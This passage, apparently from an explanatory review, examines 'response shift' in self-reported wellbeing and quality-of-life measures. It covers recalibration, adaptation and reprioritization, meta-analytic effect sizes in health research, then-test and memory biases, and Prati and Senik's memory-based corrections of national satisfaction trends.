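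They also considered whether the recovery was only recalibration. A respondent might think of herself as a happy 7, "bearing in mind that I am disabled". They answered that long-disabled people still gave lower ratings than before their disability, which seemed inconsistent with a fundamental change in how respondents used the scale. This is a good argument against recalibration large enough to hide the whole loss, but recalibration could still account for the partial recovery.

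Scores on the General Health Questionnaire, a separate measure of psychological distress, recovered as well. Its questions cover specific symptoms such as lost sleep, so a changed idea of the good life is less likely to affect the answers. However, respondents compare themselves with how they usually are, and after three years of disability their usual state may be worse than it was before.

Reports of momentary mood avoid some of these difficulties. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) collected such reports from patients with kidney failure who need a machine to filter their blood. According to Oswald and Powdthavee, the study gave little evidence that these patients were less happy than healthy people. Patients reporting their current mood don't have to decide what counts as a good life for someone on dialysis, though they still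 have to decide what counts as a good mood.

### Ratings against rankings

Patients also tend to rate life with their disease higher than healthy people do when they imagine it. In 2008 Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?*, tested whether this gap comes from recalibration. Their method relies on the difference between rating conditions and ranking them. If patients had only become more generous with their ratings, they would rate every condition higher, and their own disease would keep its place in the ranking. If they saw their own disease as less bad than healthy people do, they would rank it higher than healthy people do.

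Lacey and colleagues recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither from an internet panel. Everyone rated 25 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, on a scale from 0, "no better than death", to 100, an ideal quality of life. Both patient groups rated and ranked their own disease higher than the healthy group did. Neither differed from the healthy group in how it rated or ranked the other's disease. All three groups gave about the same average rating across all the conditions and used about the same range of the scale.

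The participants also rated their own lives. The healthy group averaged 82.7 and the people with lung disease averaged 73.0, while healthy people estimated life with lung disease at 54.4. So the patients were worse off than healthy people by about 10 points, rather than the 28 that healthy people would have predicted.

This is strong evidence against a general loosening of the scale, but weaker evidence against recalibration limited to one's own disease. A patient who privately adds "for someone with bad lungs" only when rating lung disease would raise both its rating and its rank. Lacey and colleagues also compared different people at one time, so patients may have rated the disease higher because they knew more about it than healthy people did, rather than because they had adapted to it. Healthy people perhaps imagined only its worst moments.

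Other studies do suggest that people change their standards to fit their situation. Lacey and colleagues describe an experiment in which older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health for someone their age than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the question just said "perfect health", they seemed to have their own age in mind. Fabian reads the same experiment as showing a standard somewhere between those for their own age and for a 20-year-old. On either reading, a person whose health declines with age could keep giving it the same rating.

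Recalibration can also hide improvements, as in a study of Tongan migrants that Fabian describes. New Zealand awards visas to Tongans by lottery, which lets researchers compare winners with otherwise similar losers. Two to five years later, the winners who had migrated typically had higher real incomes. Yet on a ten-step ladder from the poorest to the rich, they placed themselves no higher than the losers did, but said they were 0.75 steps higher than when they last lived in Tonga.

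The migrants' answers may have accurately described where they stood in New Zealand. A ladder from poor to rich prompts people to compare themselves with their neighbors, and the migrants now had richer neighbors. This could explain why their answers did not reflect a real, measurable gain in income, which otherwise looks like the effect of a changed scale.

### Plant on a shared reading of the scale

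In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, the philosopher Plant (2020) argues that people recalibrate less than all this might suggest. He starts from the idea that survey respondents want researchers to understand them. Respondents cannot ask each other how to use the scale, so they look for the interpretation that others are most likely to choose.

Plant compares this with a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station. For a happiness scale, Plant thinks the obvious choice is to treat the steps as equal and the ends as the unhappiest and happiest that anyone actually gets. Happiness has no logical limit, so if the scale went up to the happiest conceivable state, everyone would fall within a tiny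 part of it. If it stopped at a person's own average day, they would have no way to report a good day.

If everyone reads the scale this way, and keeps doing so, a one-point change means the same for different people and at different times. Plant gives the example of Sam, a tennis player who rates his happiness at 8 out of 10. An accident ends Sam's career, and a year later he rates his happiness at 8 again. He may have adapted, or he may be less happy on a scale that has shrunk. Plant favors adaptation, because people who want to be understood will keep their scale until some extreme and unexpected experience forces them to change it. Most people already know roughly how good and how bad life can be, from their own lives and other people's stories.

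Plant also points out that, in surveys, life satisfaction usually recovers after a bereavement but not after a person becomes unemployed. If major events regularly led people to recalibrate, he reasons, ratings would recover after all of them. Evolution explains the difference better, because lasting grief would keep people from finding a new partner, while continuing distress about unemployment pushes them to fix a situation that is still harming them.

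The pattern is evidence against recalibration as an automatic response to any shock, but people may recalibrate after some events and not others. Someone who expects to find another job has more reason to keep the old standard than someone with a permanent injury. Plant also lists disability among the events people do not adapt to, whereas Oswald and Powdthavee found partial adaptation.

Comparisons over time face a larger difficulty, because the best and worst lives that anyone actually leads can change, for instance through a war or a long rise in living standards. Prati and Senik interpret the scale in nearly the same way as Plant, and in their equation k and d change because the range of possible lives changes. People could therefore all agree on what a 7 means this year and still all mean something else by it in twenty years.

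Plant suggested simply asking people whether their scale had changed. Prati and Senik later did so, and most respondents said that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed to some extent. That is evidence against a fixed scale, although a small change would be enough to produce this answer. Plant (2024) still calls the argument a "tentative defence" in a revised version, *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*.

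### The 2010 dispute over the term

Researchers have used "response shift" for both recalibration, which makes a rating misleading, and adaptation, which makes a life better. In 2010 the physician Peter Ubel, who had worked on Lacey's study, and his colleagues Peeters and Smith proposed abandoning the term. According to Fabian, they objected that it "lumps together sources of measurement error" with real causes of changing quality of life. They wanted researchers to speak of recalibration and adaptation instead.

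They illustrated the point with two invented patients. A woman with a leg wound recalibrates her pain ratings after kidney stones, as the back patient did after renal colic. A man with paraplegia rates his quality of life higher over time because he has come to value what he can still do and found meaning in spirituality. The woman's new rating would mislead her doctor, but the man's doctor would learn something true and important from his. If researchers treated both changes as response shift and corrected for them, they would remove the man's real improvement from the results along with the woman's error.

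Sprangers and Schwartz, who wrote the 1999 definition, agreed that the term covered distinct things and that people used it too loosely. They also accepted that the man's quality of life was better, but denied that his two scores showed a true change in the strict statistical sense, which requires both scores to measure the same thing. His first score was mostly about physical ability and his later one was partly about spirituality, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much he had gained. They added that this is a problem only for comparisons, and that a high score at a single time can be taken at face value.

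They also saw no need to choose between recalibration and adaptation, since adaptation is a process and recalibration is one of its possible results. In their example, a man who is anxious about radiotherapy for prostate cancer meets other patients who are doing much worse and decides that he is fairly well off. His mood really improves a little, and he also starts to rate it by a different standard. This is much the same as the reference point shift that Fabian later described. They proposed keeping the term "response shift" and always specifying which of its three forms is meant.

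In *An opportunity to refine our understanding of "response shift"*, Reeve (2010) also saw no advantage in dropping a term that researchers knew well and that had changed how they thought about measuring quality of life over time. He preferred to refine the language and teach better study design, including more careful choices of what to measure, which questionnaires to use and whom to study. In their rejoinder, *Why should changing the bathwater have to harm the baby?*, Ubel and Smith (2010) stressed how much the two sides agreed on. Both accepted that the term described its subject poorly and that researchers often misunderstood it.

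Researchers still use the term, as the definitions of 2021 and 2023 show. But Ubel's side had the stronger argument about what readers of a study need to know. A patient or doctor who learns that response shift accounts for one point of a two-point rise still doesn't know whether that point is good news. Sprangers and Schwartz were right, though, that a person can be better off even when the two scores are not comparable.

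### When a person's priorities change

Reprioritization is the hardest kind of response shift to classify as either error or real change. Lacey and colleagues treat it as potentially real change. They describe a woman with a disability who may truly become happier by caring less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits.

Fabian recounts a less clear case, of a man in chemotherapy who took part in an interview study. Early in his treatment, interviewers asked him whether his illness limited his hobbies. He answered "quite a bit", because his hobby was gardening and it had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could not garden at all, but he had taken up reading, and he answered "a little". By his earlier choices he was worse off, since before his illness he could have read and had gardened instead. But perhaps he had discovered that he liked reading just as much.

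An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the man rates his gardening at 8 and his reading at 5 before his illness, and at 4 and 7 afterwards. At first, gardening makes up 80% of how he judges his leisure and reading 20%. Later the weights are reversed.

| | Before illness | After illness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights (80% gardening, 20% reading) | 7.4 | 4.6 | −2.8 |
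| New weights (20% gardening, 80% reading) | 5.6 | 6.4 | +0.8 |
| What he reports at each time | 7.4 | 6.4 | −1.0 |

His leisure has become much worse by his old priorities and slightly better by his new ones. His reports show a moderate decline, which matches neither. He has used the scale correctly, and his ratings of gardening and reading mean what they always did. Economists face a similar problem when they compare the cost of living in two years in which people bought different things, because the answer depends on which year's shopping basket they use.

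As with the crash patient, whether the report of 6.4 is correct depends on what wellbeing is. In Prati and Senik's models, the man's weights belong in h if wellbeing is how well his life goes by his own priorities, and in f if it is something else, such as how pleasant his days are.

Researchers could settle part of this by asking the man about his mood at random moments. If his afternoons with a book are as pleasant as his afternoons in the garden were, his new priorities have probably made a difference to how he feels. The ranking method cannot help in the same way, because new priorities would change how he ranks things as well as how he rates them. If his mood turned out to be lower than before, he could still reply that he now cares more about what he reads than about how cheerful he is. Whether to accept that reply depends on which of his standards should count, and researchers cannot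 determine that from his ratings.

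## How common and how large response shift is in health research

In *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (2023), Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues tried to collect all the published figures on how often patients' standards change and by how much. They searched six databases for English-language work published before 2021, using "response shift" and related terms. They kept studies that followed people over time with a patient-reported outcome measure and tested for response shift statistically. Of 1,906 records, 150 studies qualified, 45 of them about people with cancer. The reviewers counted 4,868 "effects" in these studies, each one a test for one kind of response shift in one score or questionnaire item.

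### Counting studies and counting tests

Of the 150 studies, 130 (86.7%) detected response shift, but only 793 of the 4,868 tests (16.3%) did. A study counts as detecting it if any one of its tests does, and the average study ran about 32 tests.

If no patient's standards ever changed and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a study with 32 independent tests would have a 1 − 0.95³² chance of at least one false alarm, or about 81%. The 86.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that response shift is common. The 16.3% figure is more informative, since false alarms alone would produce about 5%.

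The results also depend heavily on the method. In 82 studies, researchers used the then-test, in which patients rate after treatment how they were before it. These studies ran about 12 tests each and found response shift in 39.2% of them. Another 44 studies used structural equation models, which check whether the parts of a questionnaire relate to the thing measured in the same way each time. These studies ran about 71 tests each and found response shift in 7.7% of them. The models usually start with one overall test, which limits false alarms, but they miss shifts that affect only a minority of patients.

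In a second paper, Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024) extended the search to May 2023 and found 173 studies. After adjusting for differences between the studies, they estimated that a test has a 20% chance of detecting response shift overall, 30% for the then-test and 14% for the statistical models. All these studies looked for response shift, probably where researchers expected it, so the rate in health research generally could be lower.

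### The size of the shifts

In 2023, Sawatzky and colleagues obtained Cohen's d for 1,062 effects from 91 studies. The median for recalibration was 0.22 with both the then-test and structural equation models. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, that is 4.4 points. The middle half of the then-test results ran from 0.10 to 0.38. When the reviewers divided the studies by type of patient, design or questionnaire, most medians for recalibration fell between 0.20 and 0.30. The medians for reprioritization and reconceptualization rarely exceeded 0.15, but they came from far fewer results.

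Earlier reviews found similar results. Schwartz and colleagues' meta-analysis of then-test studies published up to 2005 found effect sizes from 0.08 to 0.32. A 2019 review of cancer research included 17 studies that reported effect sizes. Twelve found negligible or small effects, four found moderate ones and one found a large one. These reviews are only partly independent of the 2023 review, which covers the same literature.

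The 2024 paper by Sawatzky and colleagues gives a somewhat higher average of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.34. Unlike a median, an average rises when a few results are very large.

Both papers record only the size of each shift, not its direction. An average of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that patients' ratings are usually too high, or usually too low, by that much. Leaving out direction also prevents chance differences from cancelling out in the average. In a study of 50 patients with no response shift, chance alone would typically produce a d of about 0.1. The median for recalibration was higher in the smallest studies (0.26) than in studies of 255 to 410 people (0.15). But sample size did not help explain the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis, so chance is probably not the main source of the reported shifts.

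### Illness, treatment and time

The two papers give these sizes for different illnesses and treatments, with the number of effects in brackets:

| Group | Median recalibration, 2023 | Adjusted average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.22 (665) | 0.31 (429) |
| Orthopedic conditions | 0.43 (77) | 0.37 (79) |
| Stroke | 0.28 (21) | 0.16 (14) |
| Mental health conditions | 0.49 (1) | 0.43 (8) |
| No medical condition | 0.23 (25) | 0.41 (25) |
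| Medical treatment | 0.22 (689) | 0.28 (528) |
| Psychological treatment | 0.23 (65) | 0.38 (66) |
| No treatment, or unclear | 0.21 (217) | 0.26 (122) |

Orthopedic patients show fairly large shifts in both columns. The figures for stroke and mental health come from too few results to support any conclusion.

Psychological treatment is especially relevant because therapists often try to change how patients judge their lives. The 2024 average is higher for psychological than for medical treatment, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the 2023 medians are almost equal. In *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed four controlled trials. In the combined data from two trials of an online therapy for insomnia, treated patients' ratings of how hard it was to stay asleep fell further than their overall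 improvement would predict, by a d of 0.75. The control group showed no significant shift. Allowing for the treated patients' shift reduced the estimated overall improvement in insomnia only from 1.92 to 1.75.

This counts as recalibration in the model, but the therapy included limiting patients' time in bed so that they spent more of it asleep. Their ability to stay asleep may actually have improved more than their other symptoms.

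In a trial of group therapy for cancer survivors, a relationship with God or a higher order came to count more towards personal meaning among treated patients and less among controls. In a trial of therapy for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, low mood came to count less towards depression among both treated patients and controls. Neither shift made much difference to its trial's result. The controls' shifts show that people's priorities can change within a couple of months without therapy.

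The evidence is inconsistent on whether response shift is larger over longer intervals. The 2023 paper lists 90 studies with more than 12 months between measurements and 23 with one to six months. The 2024 paper, which added studies and dropped only two, lists 25 and 97. One of the tables almost certainly has the two labels swapped. Both papers report the largest shifts, 0.40 and 0.45, in a group of about 50 effects, but this group is labelled one to six months in the 2023 paper and over 12 months in the 2024 paper. The 2024 version seems more plausible, since few studies follow patients for more than a year.

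### When the treatment effect is also small

A response shift of 0.2 or 0.3 matters more when a treatment has a small effect. It would hardly matter if the treatment changed patients' scores by 1.5, but many treatments change them by far less. Sawatzky and colleagues note a review which found that showing doctors their patients' questionnaire answers had only small effects on the patients' health.

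Suppose a treatment improves patients' wellbeing by a d of 0.3, or 6 points on the questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20. If the treated patients also become stricter and rate the same life 3 points lower, a shift smaller than the 2023 median, their scores rise by only 3 points and the gain appears to be 0.15, half its true size. If they instead become more generous by 6 points, a shift equal to the 2024 average, their scores rise by 12 points and the gain appears to be 0.6, twice its true size.

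Halving an effect also makes it much harder to detect. A trial with two equal groups needs about 175 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but about 700 per group for a difference of 0.15.

As in the platforms' experiments, a control group cancels out only the shift that both groups share. Treatments can cause shifts of different sizes or directions, as Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making*.

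*Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined how often response shift changes what researchers conclude. The team returned to the 173 studies and was able to compare 502 results, from 89 of the studies, before and after adjustment for response shift. In 41% of these results, adjustment changed the statistical significance, whether the change counted as small, medium or large, or a decision based on the result. Decisions changed in only 12 results, or 2%, though few studies considered decisions.

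One of those 12 came from a study of adolescents whose mood seemed to have worsened over a year but had improved after adjustment for response shift. Two more came from a study of 74 people who had knee replacements in Singapore. Adjustment changed the cost of each additional year of healthy life by as much as $29,167, which made the operation cost-effective when measured with one of the questionnaires. The knee study needs caution because it also produced an effect size (d) of 6.9, the largest in the 2023 review.

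Adjusting for response shift made the result larger in 115 of the 158 cases where it changed the result's size. A smaller review of clinical trials, *Listening to the elephant in the room* (Schwartz, Huang and colleagues, 2022), similarly concluded that response shift had obscured the effect of treatment in seven of ten trials. In one of the largest recent studies, of 3,389 people in Alberta who had knee replacements, adjustment also increased the estimated improvement, by about 25% at three months and 20% at a year (*Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research).

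So response shift may hide benefits more often than it exaggerates them. However, 83% of the results Verdam and colleagues could check came from the then-test. If recovered patients remember their illness as worse than it was, the then-test will also make their improvement look larger.

### Shifts in opposite directions

A group's average shift can be close to zero even if many of its members have changed their standards. If half the patients become 8 points stricter and half become 8 points more generous, the group average stays accurate even though every patient's score is off by 8 points.

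Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, followed 171 people, with an average age of 24, who had surgery to rebuild a knee ligament. A year later, patients rated again how well they had been able to do sports before the operation. On average, the new ratings were 2.9 points lower than the originals on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. But 32% of patients now rated their earlier ability more than 10 points lower, and 27% rated it more than 10 points higher.

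Some of this spread is ordinary inconsistency. When planning the study, Marmura and colleagues expected a patient's scores to vary by about 10 points from one occasion to another. If that is the standard deviation, two ratings of the same knee will differ by more than 10 points almost half the time, or about 24% in each direction, even without response shift. The sports result is not far above that. The result for symptoms such as stiffness and swelling is much harder to explain this way, because 62% of patients rated their earlier symptoms as worse than they had at the time and only 13% rated them as better.

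On all six scores, the average gap between old and new ratings was larger two years after surgery than one year after. Standards could keep changing, or memories could keep fading. In the Alberta study, which did not rely on memory, the shift shrank between three months and a year.

### What patients said had changed

Interviews can show whether patients' thinking changes in ways that match these numbers. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 studies that asked patients, or in one case their therapists, about such changes. Ten reported recalibration, with patients coming to compare themselves with an earlier, worse period of their illness or with people who were sicker, and many lowering their expectations.

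In a study of 28 people who had received stem cell transplants, 15 described a new standard for a good quality of life. Some called their quality of life good for their age, or good considering what they had been through. Sixteen said their priorities had changed, with work, money and a tidy home mattering less and family and friends more. People with spinal cord injuries said they kept their expectations low to avoid disappointment. In a study of radiotherapy patients, the patients changed their standard of comparison in 152 of 342 pairs of answers. Before treatment, they compared their present life with life before cancer in most answers. Afterwards, they might compare themselves with how they were in the first weeks of radiotherapy or with other people with cancer.

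When researchers asked 65 cancer patients about their ratings of fatigue, 51 gave no sign of response shift. Of the other 14, 11 now thought some of their early symptoms had been milder than they first reported, and six thought some had been worse. These counts include three patients who said both, so shifts can go in opposite directions even within one person.

Ten of the 14 studies raised other possible explanations. Patients might have forgotten how they felt, or struggled to put it into words. Some might have wanted to present themselves well, and in one study interviewers had reminded patients of their earlier answers. Other events in patients' lives could also have affected their answers. Men treated for prostate cancer left incontinence and impotence out of their health ratings because they did not regard them as health problems, although they readily described both when asked.

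Schick-Makaroff and colleagues conclude that none of these explanations rules out response shift, which is true but is only weak evidence that it occurred. They also count all 14 studies as having found evidence of it, although in one, patients' ratings of imaginary people with psoriasis rose and fell with no clear direction. The interviews establish that some patients knowingly change their standards, but not how many points this adds to or takes from a score.

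### Missing results and no true value

The published effect sizes are a selective sample. In the 2024 analysis, Sawatzky and colleagues could obtain sizes for 90% of the effects tested with the then-test but only 3.2% of those tested with structural equation models. The missing effects are probably smaller, because in the 2023 review, 95.5% of the structural equation results with a known size were detections, compared with 7.7% of all such tests. If every missing effect in the 2024 analysis were zero, the average would drop from 0.30 to about 0.04. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the average depends on unreported results. Studies that find no response shift may also be harder to publish.

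Even with complete reporting, researchers would have no true value to check their results against. The reviewers therefore accepted each study's conclusion about whether response shift had occurred. Faulty memory, or one symptom improving faster than the others, can produce a difference that looks like response shift. Nobody yet knows how much of the average of 0.30 comes from these causes.

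## Detecting response shift by asking extra questions

A person's ratings from before and after a treatment cannot show whether their standard changed in between. Researchers therefore ask extra questions, such as asking people to rate their earlier state again or to rate somebody else's life. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* reviews 11 ways of detecting response shift, some based on extra questions and some on statistics. All of them depend on assumptions and leave other explanations open, and only six separate a change in the score from a change in what the score is meant to measure.

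### The then-test

Suppose a patient rates her quality of life at 5 before treatment and 7 after it. Just after she gives the 7, a researcher asks her to rate again how she was before the treatment, and she answers 6. She gave the 7 and the 6 within minutes of each other, so she presumably used the same standard for both, and the researcher counts the one-point difference as real improvement from the treatment. The 5 and the 6 describe the same period, so the researcher attributes the one-point difference between them to recalibration, meaning that she now uses the scale more generously.

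The argument for trusting the later rating is that people sometimes learn from a treatment what the scale should cover. In *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II*, researchers chose this design after patients were surprised by how they felt. One said, "I never knew that I could feel like this". She could not have taken that feeling into account when she first used the scale.

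The then-test can detect only recalibration, and only if the patient remembers her earlier state correctly. In general,

new rating of the past = original rating + change in standard + memory error

The patient's ratings of 5, 7 and 6 fit more than one explanation. The 6 could be 5 + 1 + 0, as the researcher supposed. It could also be 5 + 0 + 1, meaning that she uses the scale as she always did but has forgotten some of her worst days. The treatment then really helped her by two points, and the correction would remove half of that benefit. Or the 6 could be 5 + 2 − 1, meaning that she has become two points more generous, remembers the past as worse than it was, and has not improved at all.

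Asking patients to recall their original number does not always help. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* describes an invented patient who sees his doctor six months after prostate surgery and rates his health at 5 out of 10. He now rates his health at the time of the surgery at 9. He believes he told the doctor 6, but the file has a 3. His health has improved by two points compared with the 3, but worsened by four compared with the 9 and by one compared with the 6. His other symptoms are worse now, but when the doctor reads out the old notes, he remembers how anxious he had been. His 9 came partly from learning how bad symptoms could get and partly from forgetting the anxiety.

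*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* questions the then-test's other assumption, that people think in the same way about the present and the past when they rate them together. The then-test may therefore replace one bias with another.

### How people remember their own wellbeing

*Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (Prati and Senik, 2022) compared remembered satisfaction with the ratings people had given at the time, using four surveys of more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany. On average, people remembered being less satisfied than they had reported, so they overstated how much their lives had improved. Happy people showed this pattern, but unhappy people overstated how much their lives had worsened.

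An earlier version, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020), gives the British results in detail. Each year, respondents rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 and told interviewers whether they were more satisfied than a year before, less satisfied or about the same. Their answers matched the change in their ratings a little under half the time. Prati and Senik then estimated how a typical respondent, a married woman with a job, would answer if she gave the same rating two years running. If she gave a 6 both times, she had a 34% chance of saying she was more satisfied and a 4.5% chance of saying she was less satisfied. If she gave a 3 both times, the two chances were almost exactly reversed.

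These memories still contain information. In 2016, a German survey asked people which of nine line drawings best represented their satisfaction over the past ten years. The Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?* reports that the 11,056 participants generally chose drawings that reflected the ratings they had given over those years. But people who had similar ratings in 2006 and 2016 chose different drawings. Those who chose a steady rise rated their present satisfaction above 8 on average, and those who chose a steady fall were much less satisfied.

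Prati and Senik suggest two explanations. People may want a flattering story, in which a happy person has progressed and an unhappy person is only going through a bad patch. Or they may be unsure how they felt and guess closer to the average, which makes a happy person's past look worse and an unhappy person's past look better.

All of this is memory error only if people's scales stayed the same, as Prati and Senik assumed in 2020. The woman who rates her life at 6 both times but reports an improvement could be right if she has become a stricter judge, and the woman who rates hers at 3 both times but reports a decline could be right if she now expects less.

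### Implicit theories of change

People may also infer their past state instead of remembering it, using an implicit theory of change, which is a belief, usually unspoken, about how much something changes with time or treatment. When the researcher asks the patient how she was before treatment, she may start from her present 7. If she thinks such a treatment raises scores by about a point, she may subtract that point and answer 6, regardless of how she felt at the time.

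In a study of people who had lost their teeth, *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, whether dentures appeared to help depended on which ratings of the past the researchers used. Three months after the patients received dentures, the researchers found a benefit when they compared the patients' current quality of life with their new ratings of the past, but no treatment effect when they used the original ratings. They thought patients were unlikely to have misremembered much over three months, but accepted that patients might have lowered their ratings of the past because they expected good dentures to improve their health. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to show that wearing dentures made the patients better judges of their earlier quality of life.

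### Correcting national averages with memories

In their 2026 paper, Prati and Senik applied the logic of the then-test to whole countries. They now attributed most of the gap between remembered and original ratings to recalibration, which reversed their earlier assumption. In the reporting equation they use, k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved and d is how much the scale has stretched. When people rate their past, they use today's k and d, so

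remembered rating = (old h − k)/d − m

where h is latent satisfaction and m is the average amount by which people remember their past as worse than it was. People use the same k and d for their present rating, so k cancels out when a researcher subtracts one from the other:

new h = old h + d × (present rating − remembered rating − m)

Prati and Senik repeat this step for each survey period, building each estimate on the one before. They still don't know d, so they work out two cases. In the shift case, both ends of the scale move by the same amount and d stays at 1. In the stretch case, only the top moves.

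In the first step for the United States, for example, Americans rated their lives at 6.59 on average in 1959–63 and 6.81 in 1964–68. In the later period, they also rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92, which is 0.67 below the original rating. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of this gap to memory and 0.55 to a stricter scale. In the shift case, latent satisfaction in 1964–68 is therefore 6.81 + 0.55 = 7.36 on the original scale. In the stretch case, the scale has grown by a factor of 6.59/(5.92 + 0.12), or about 1.091, so latent satisfaction is 6.81 × 1.091, or about 7.43.

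The full results were:

| Country and period | Ratings at the time | Corrected, shift case | Corrected, stretch case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | 6.59 to 7.11 | 6.59 to 12.68 | 6.59 to 17.21 |
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 to 7.69 | 7.30 to 6.71 | 7.30 to 6.71 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 to 6.72 | 6.72 to 6.61 | 6.72 to 6.61 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 to 4.67 | 4.66 to 2.66 | 4.66 to 3.26 |

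Corrected values can exceed 10 because they are expressed on the scale as people understood it in a base year. The base year is the first year of each series, except in Germany, where it is 2022.

In the American series, latent satisfaction almost doubles in the shift case and rises to 2.6 times its starting level in the stretch case, while income per person nearly triples. Prati and Senik treat these increases as upper limits because the correction does not allow for hedonic adaptation. They do not believe that Americans became twice as happy, and think the truth lies between the corrected figures and the flat ratings.

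The paper's figures for 1998 are also inconsistent. It lists an average present rating of 7.10 and a remembered rating of 5.70, but a difference of 0.40 instead of 1.40. If the remembered rating was actually 6.70, the final figure in the shift case would be about 11.7, which is a point lower but still a large rise.

### The assumption of a constant memory error

The results depend much more on m. To estimate it, Prati and Senik surveyed about 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart, in January 2024. They reasoned that hardly anyone's scale would change in two weeks, so any gap between the original and remembered ratings must be memory error. On average, people remembered their ratings as 0.12 points lower than they were. Prati and Senik then assumed that the average error is the same after one year or five.

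Prati and Senik tested this assumption with income, because a bracket in pounds cannot be recalibrated. In March 2025, 557 people in Britain recalled their monthly income from one and two years earlier, and the researchers compared these answers with what the same people had reported at the time. The average error differed by only 0.03 of a bracket between the two periods, which was not statistically significant.

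This is modest support, because people can work out their old income from what they know about their job, and because the test compared one year with two, whereas the American series is reliable only if the error is the same after two weeks and five years. Implicit theories of change would make the error depend on the length of time. Someone who believes that life generally gets better would subtract almost nothing for the last two weeks but perhaps half a point for the last five years.

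In the shift case, the entire American rise would disappear if people remembered their lives five years earlier as about 0.8 points worse than they were. Prati and Senik tried values up to 0.6 and still found a rise, though a much smaller one. They also advise against using 0.12 outside Western countries, because a similar two-week comparison in South Africa gave a gap of about 0.45.

Easterlin's own account of why people think they used to be less happy raises a further difficulty. He thinks they judge their old circumstances by their present aspirations. A woman who was content in a small apartment at 25 may rate that life a 4 at 45. Her low rating would then be weak evidence of how satisfied she was at the time, but Prati and Senik's formula would count it as evidence that she had become happier.

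### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

The American correction raises the ratings, but the same formula can also lower them. In Germany, people rated 2020, the first year of the pandemic, slightly higher at the time than they had rated 2019. But in 2022 they remembered 2020 as clearly worse, at 6.58 compared with 7.17 for 2019. Prati and Senik conclude that people expected less during the lockdowns and rated a worse life more generously. It is also possible that 2020's reputation as a terrible year lowered the ratings people gave it in 2022.

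The French survey avoids this problem because it asked people about the previous year during the pandemic, but its result is much weaker. In December 2020, French respondents gave their present lives and their lives a year earlier the same average rating, 6.72. The corrected fall in 2020 therefore comes entirely from the 0.12 points that Prati and Senik allow for memory. The lack of a reported improvement that year is still notable, since people had reported one in each of the three years before.

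The Ukrainian gap is far too large for an error of 0.12 to matter. Ukrainians rated their lives at 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, during the Russian invasion, but in 2023 they remembered 2018 as a 6.56. Their latent satisfaction falls by 2.0 points in the shift case and 1.4 in the stretch case. Recalibration is a plausible explanation, since people living through a war may come to see an ordinary day without shelling as a good one. But they may also remember peacetime as better than it felt, and the survey questioned different people in the two years.

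### Checks on the corrected scores

Prati and Senik also corrected individuals' scores. In a British panel of 990 people, changes in the corrected score had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.60 with people's answers about whether they felt better or worse than a year before, compared with 0.34 for changes in the ordinary ratings. Much of this advantage comes from how the corrected score is calculated. In the shift case, the change in a person's corrected score is the present rating minus the remembered rating and a constant, and people gave both ratings in the same interview in which they reported feeling better or worse. A faulty memory would therefore affect the corrected change and the better-or-worse answer in the same way.

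A test on German data from the 1980s is more convincing, because it compares people's scores with later events in their lives. Increases in the corrected score predicted marriage and the birth of a child in the following year better than increases in the ordinary rating did, although the two predicted the end of unemployment about equally well.

The corrected scores also changed the apparent effect of having a child. In the German data, ordinary ratings fell by 0.15 points after a birth, while corrected scores rose by 0.20 in the stretch case and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the shift case. When Prati and Senik set the memory error at 0.6, the effect was negative again in both cases. Whether the estimated effect is positive or negative therefore depends on how accurately the parents remembered life before the birth.

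### Kaiser's comparison of better and worse

A simpler question relies less on people's memories. *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports* (Kaiser, 2022) used British panel data in which people said whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about as satisfied as a year before. The method is ordinal because people rank the two years without saying how much they differ. If someone rates her life at 5 in both years but says she has become more satisfied, she is probably rating more strictly than before. If many people who lose their jobs say they are less satisfied but their ratings fall only a little, they are probably rating more generously.

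Kaiser found that events usually move satisfaction and the scale in the same direction, so ratings understate how much the events matter. Unemployment and widowhood especially affected how people used the scale. Even so, these effects were generally too small to change the sign or statistical significance of his results.

This finding is much less dramatic than the corrected American series, but the two are compatible. Kaiser looked at how particular circumstances affected individuals, whereas Prati and Senik added up changes from one five-year period to the next over half a century. Prati and Senik can also use remembered ratings to estimate the size of recalibration, which a three-way answer does not measure directly. Kaiser's method still relies on people's memories, and Prati and Senik had found in 2020 that happy and unhappy people err in opposite directions on the question he used.

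### Anchoring vignettes

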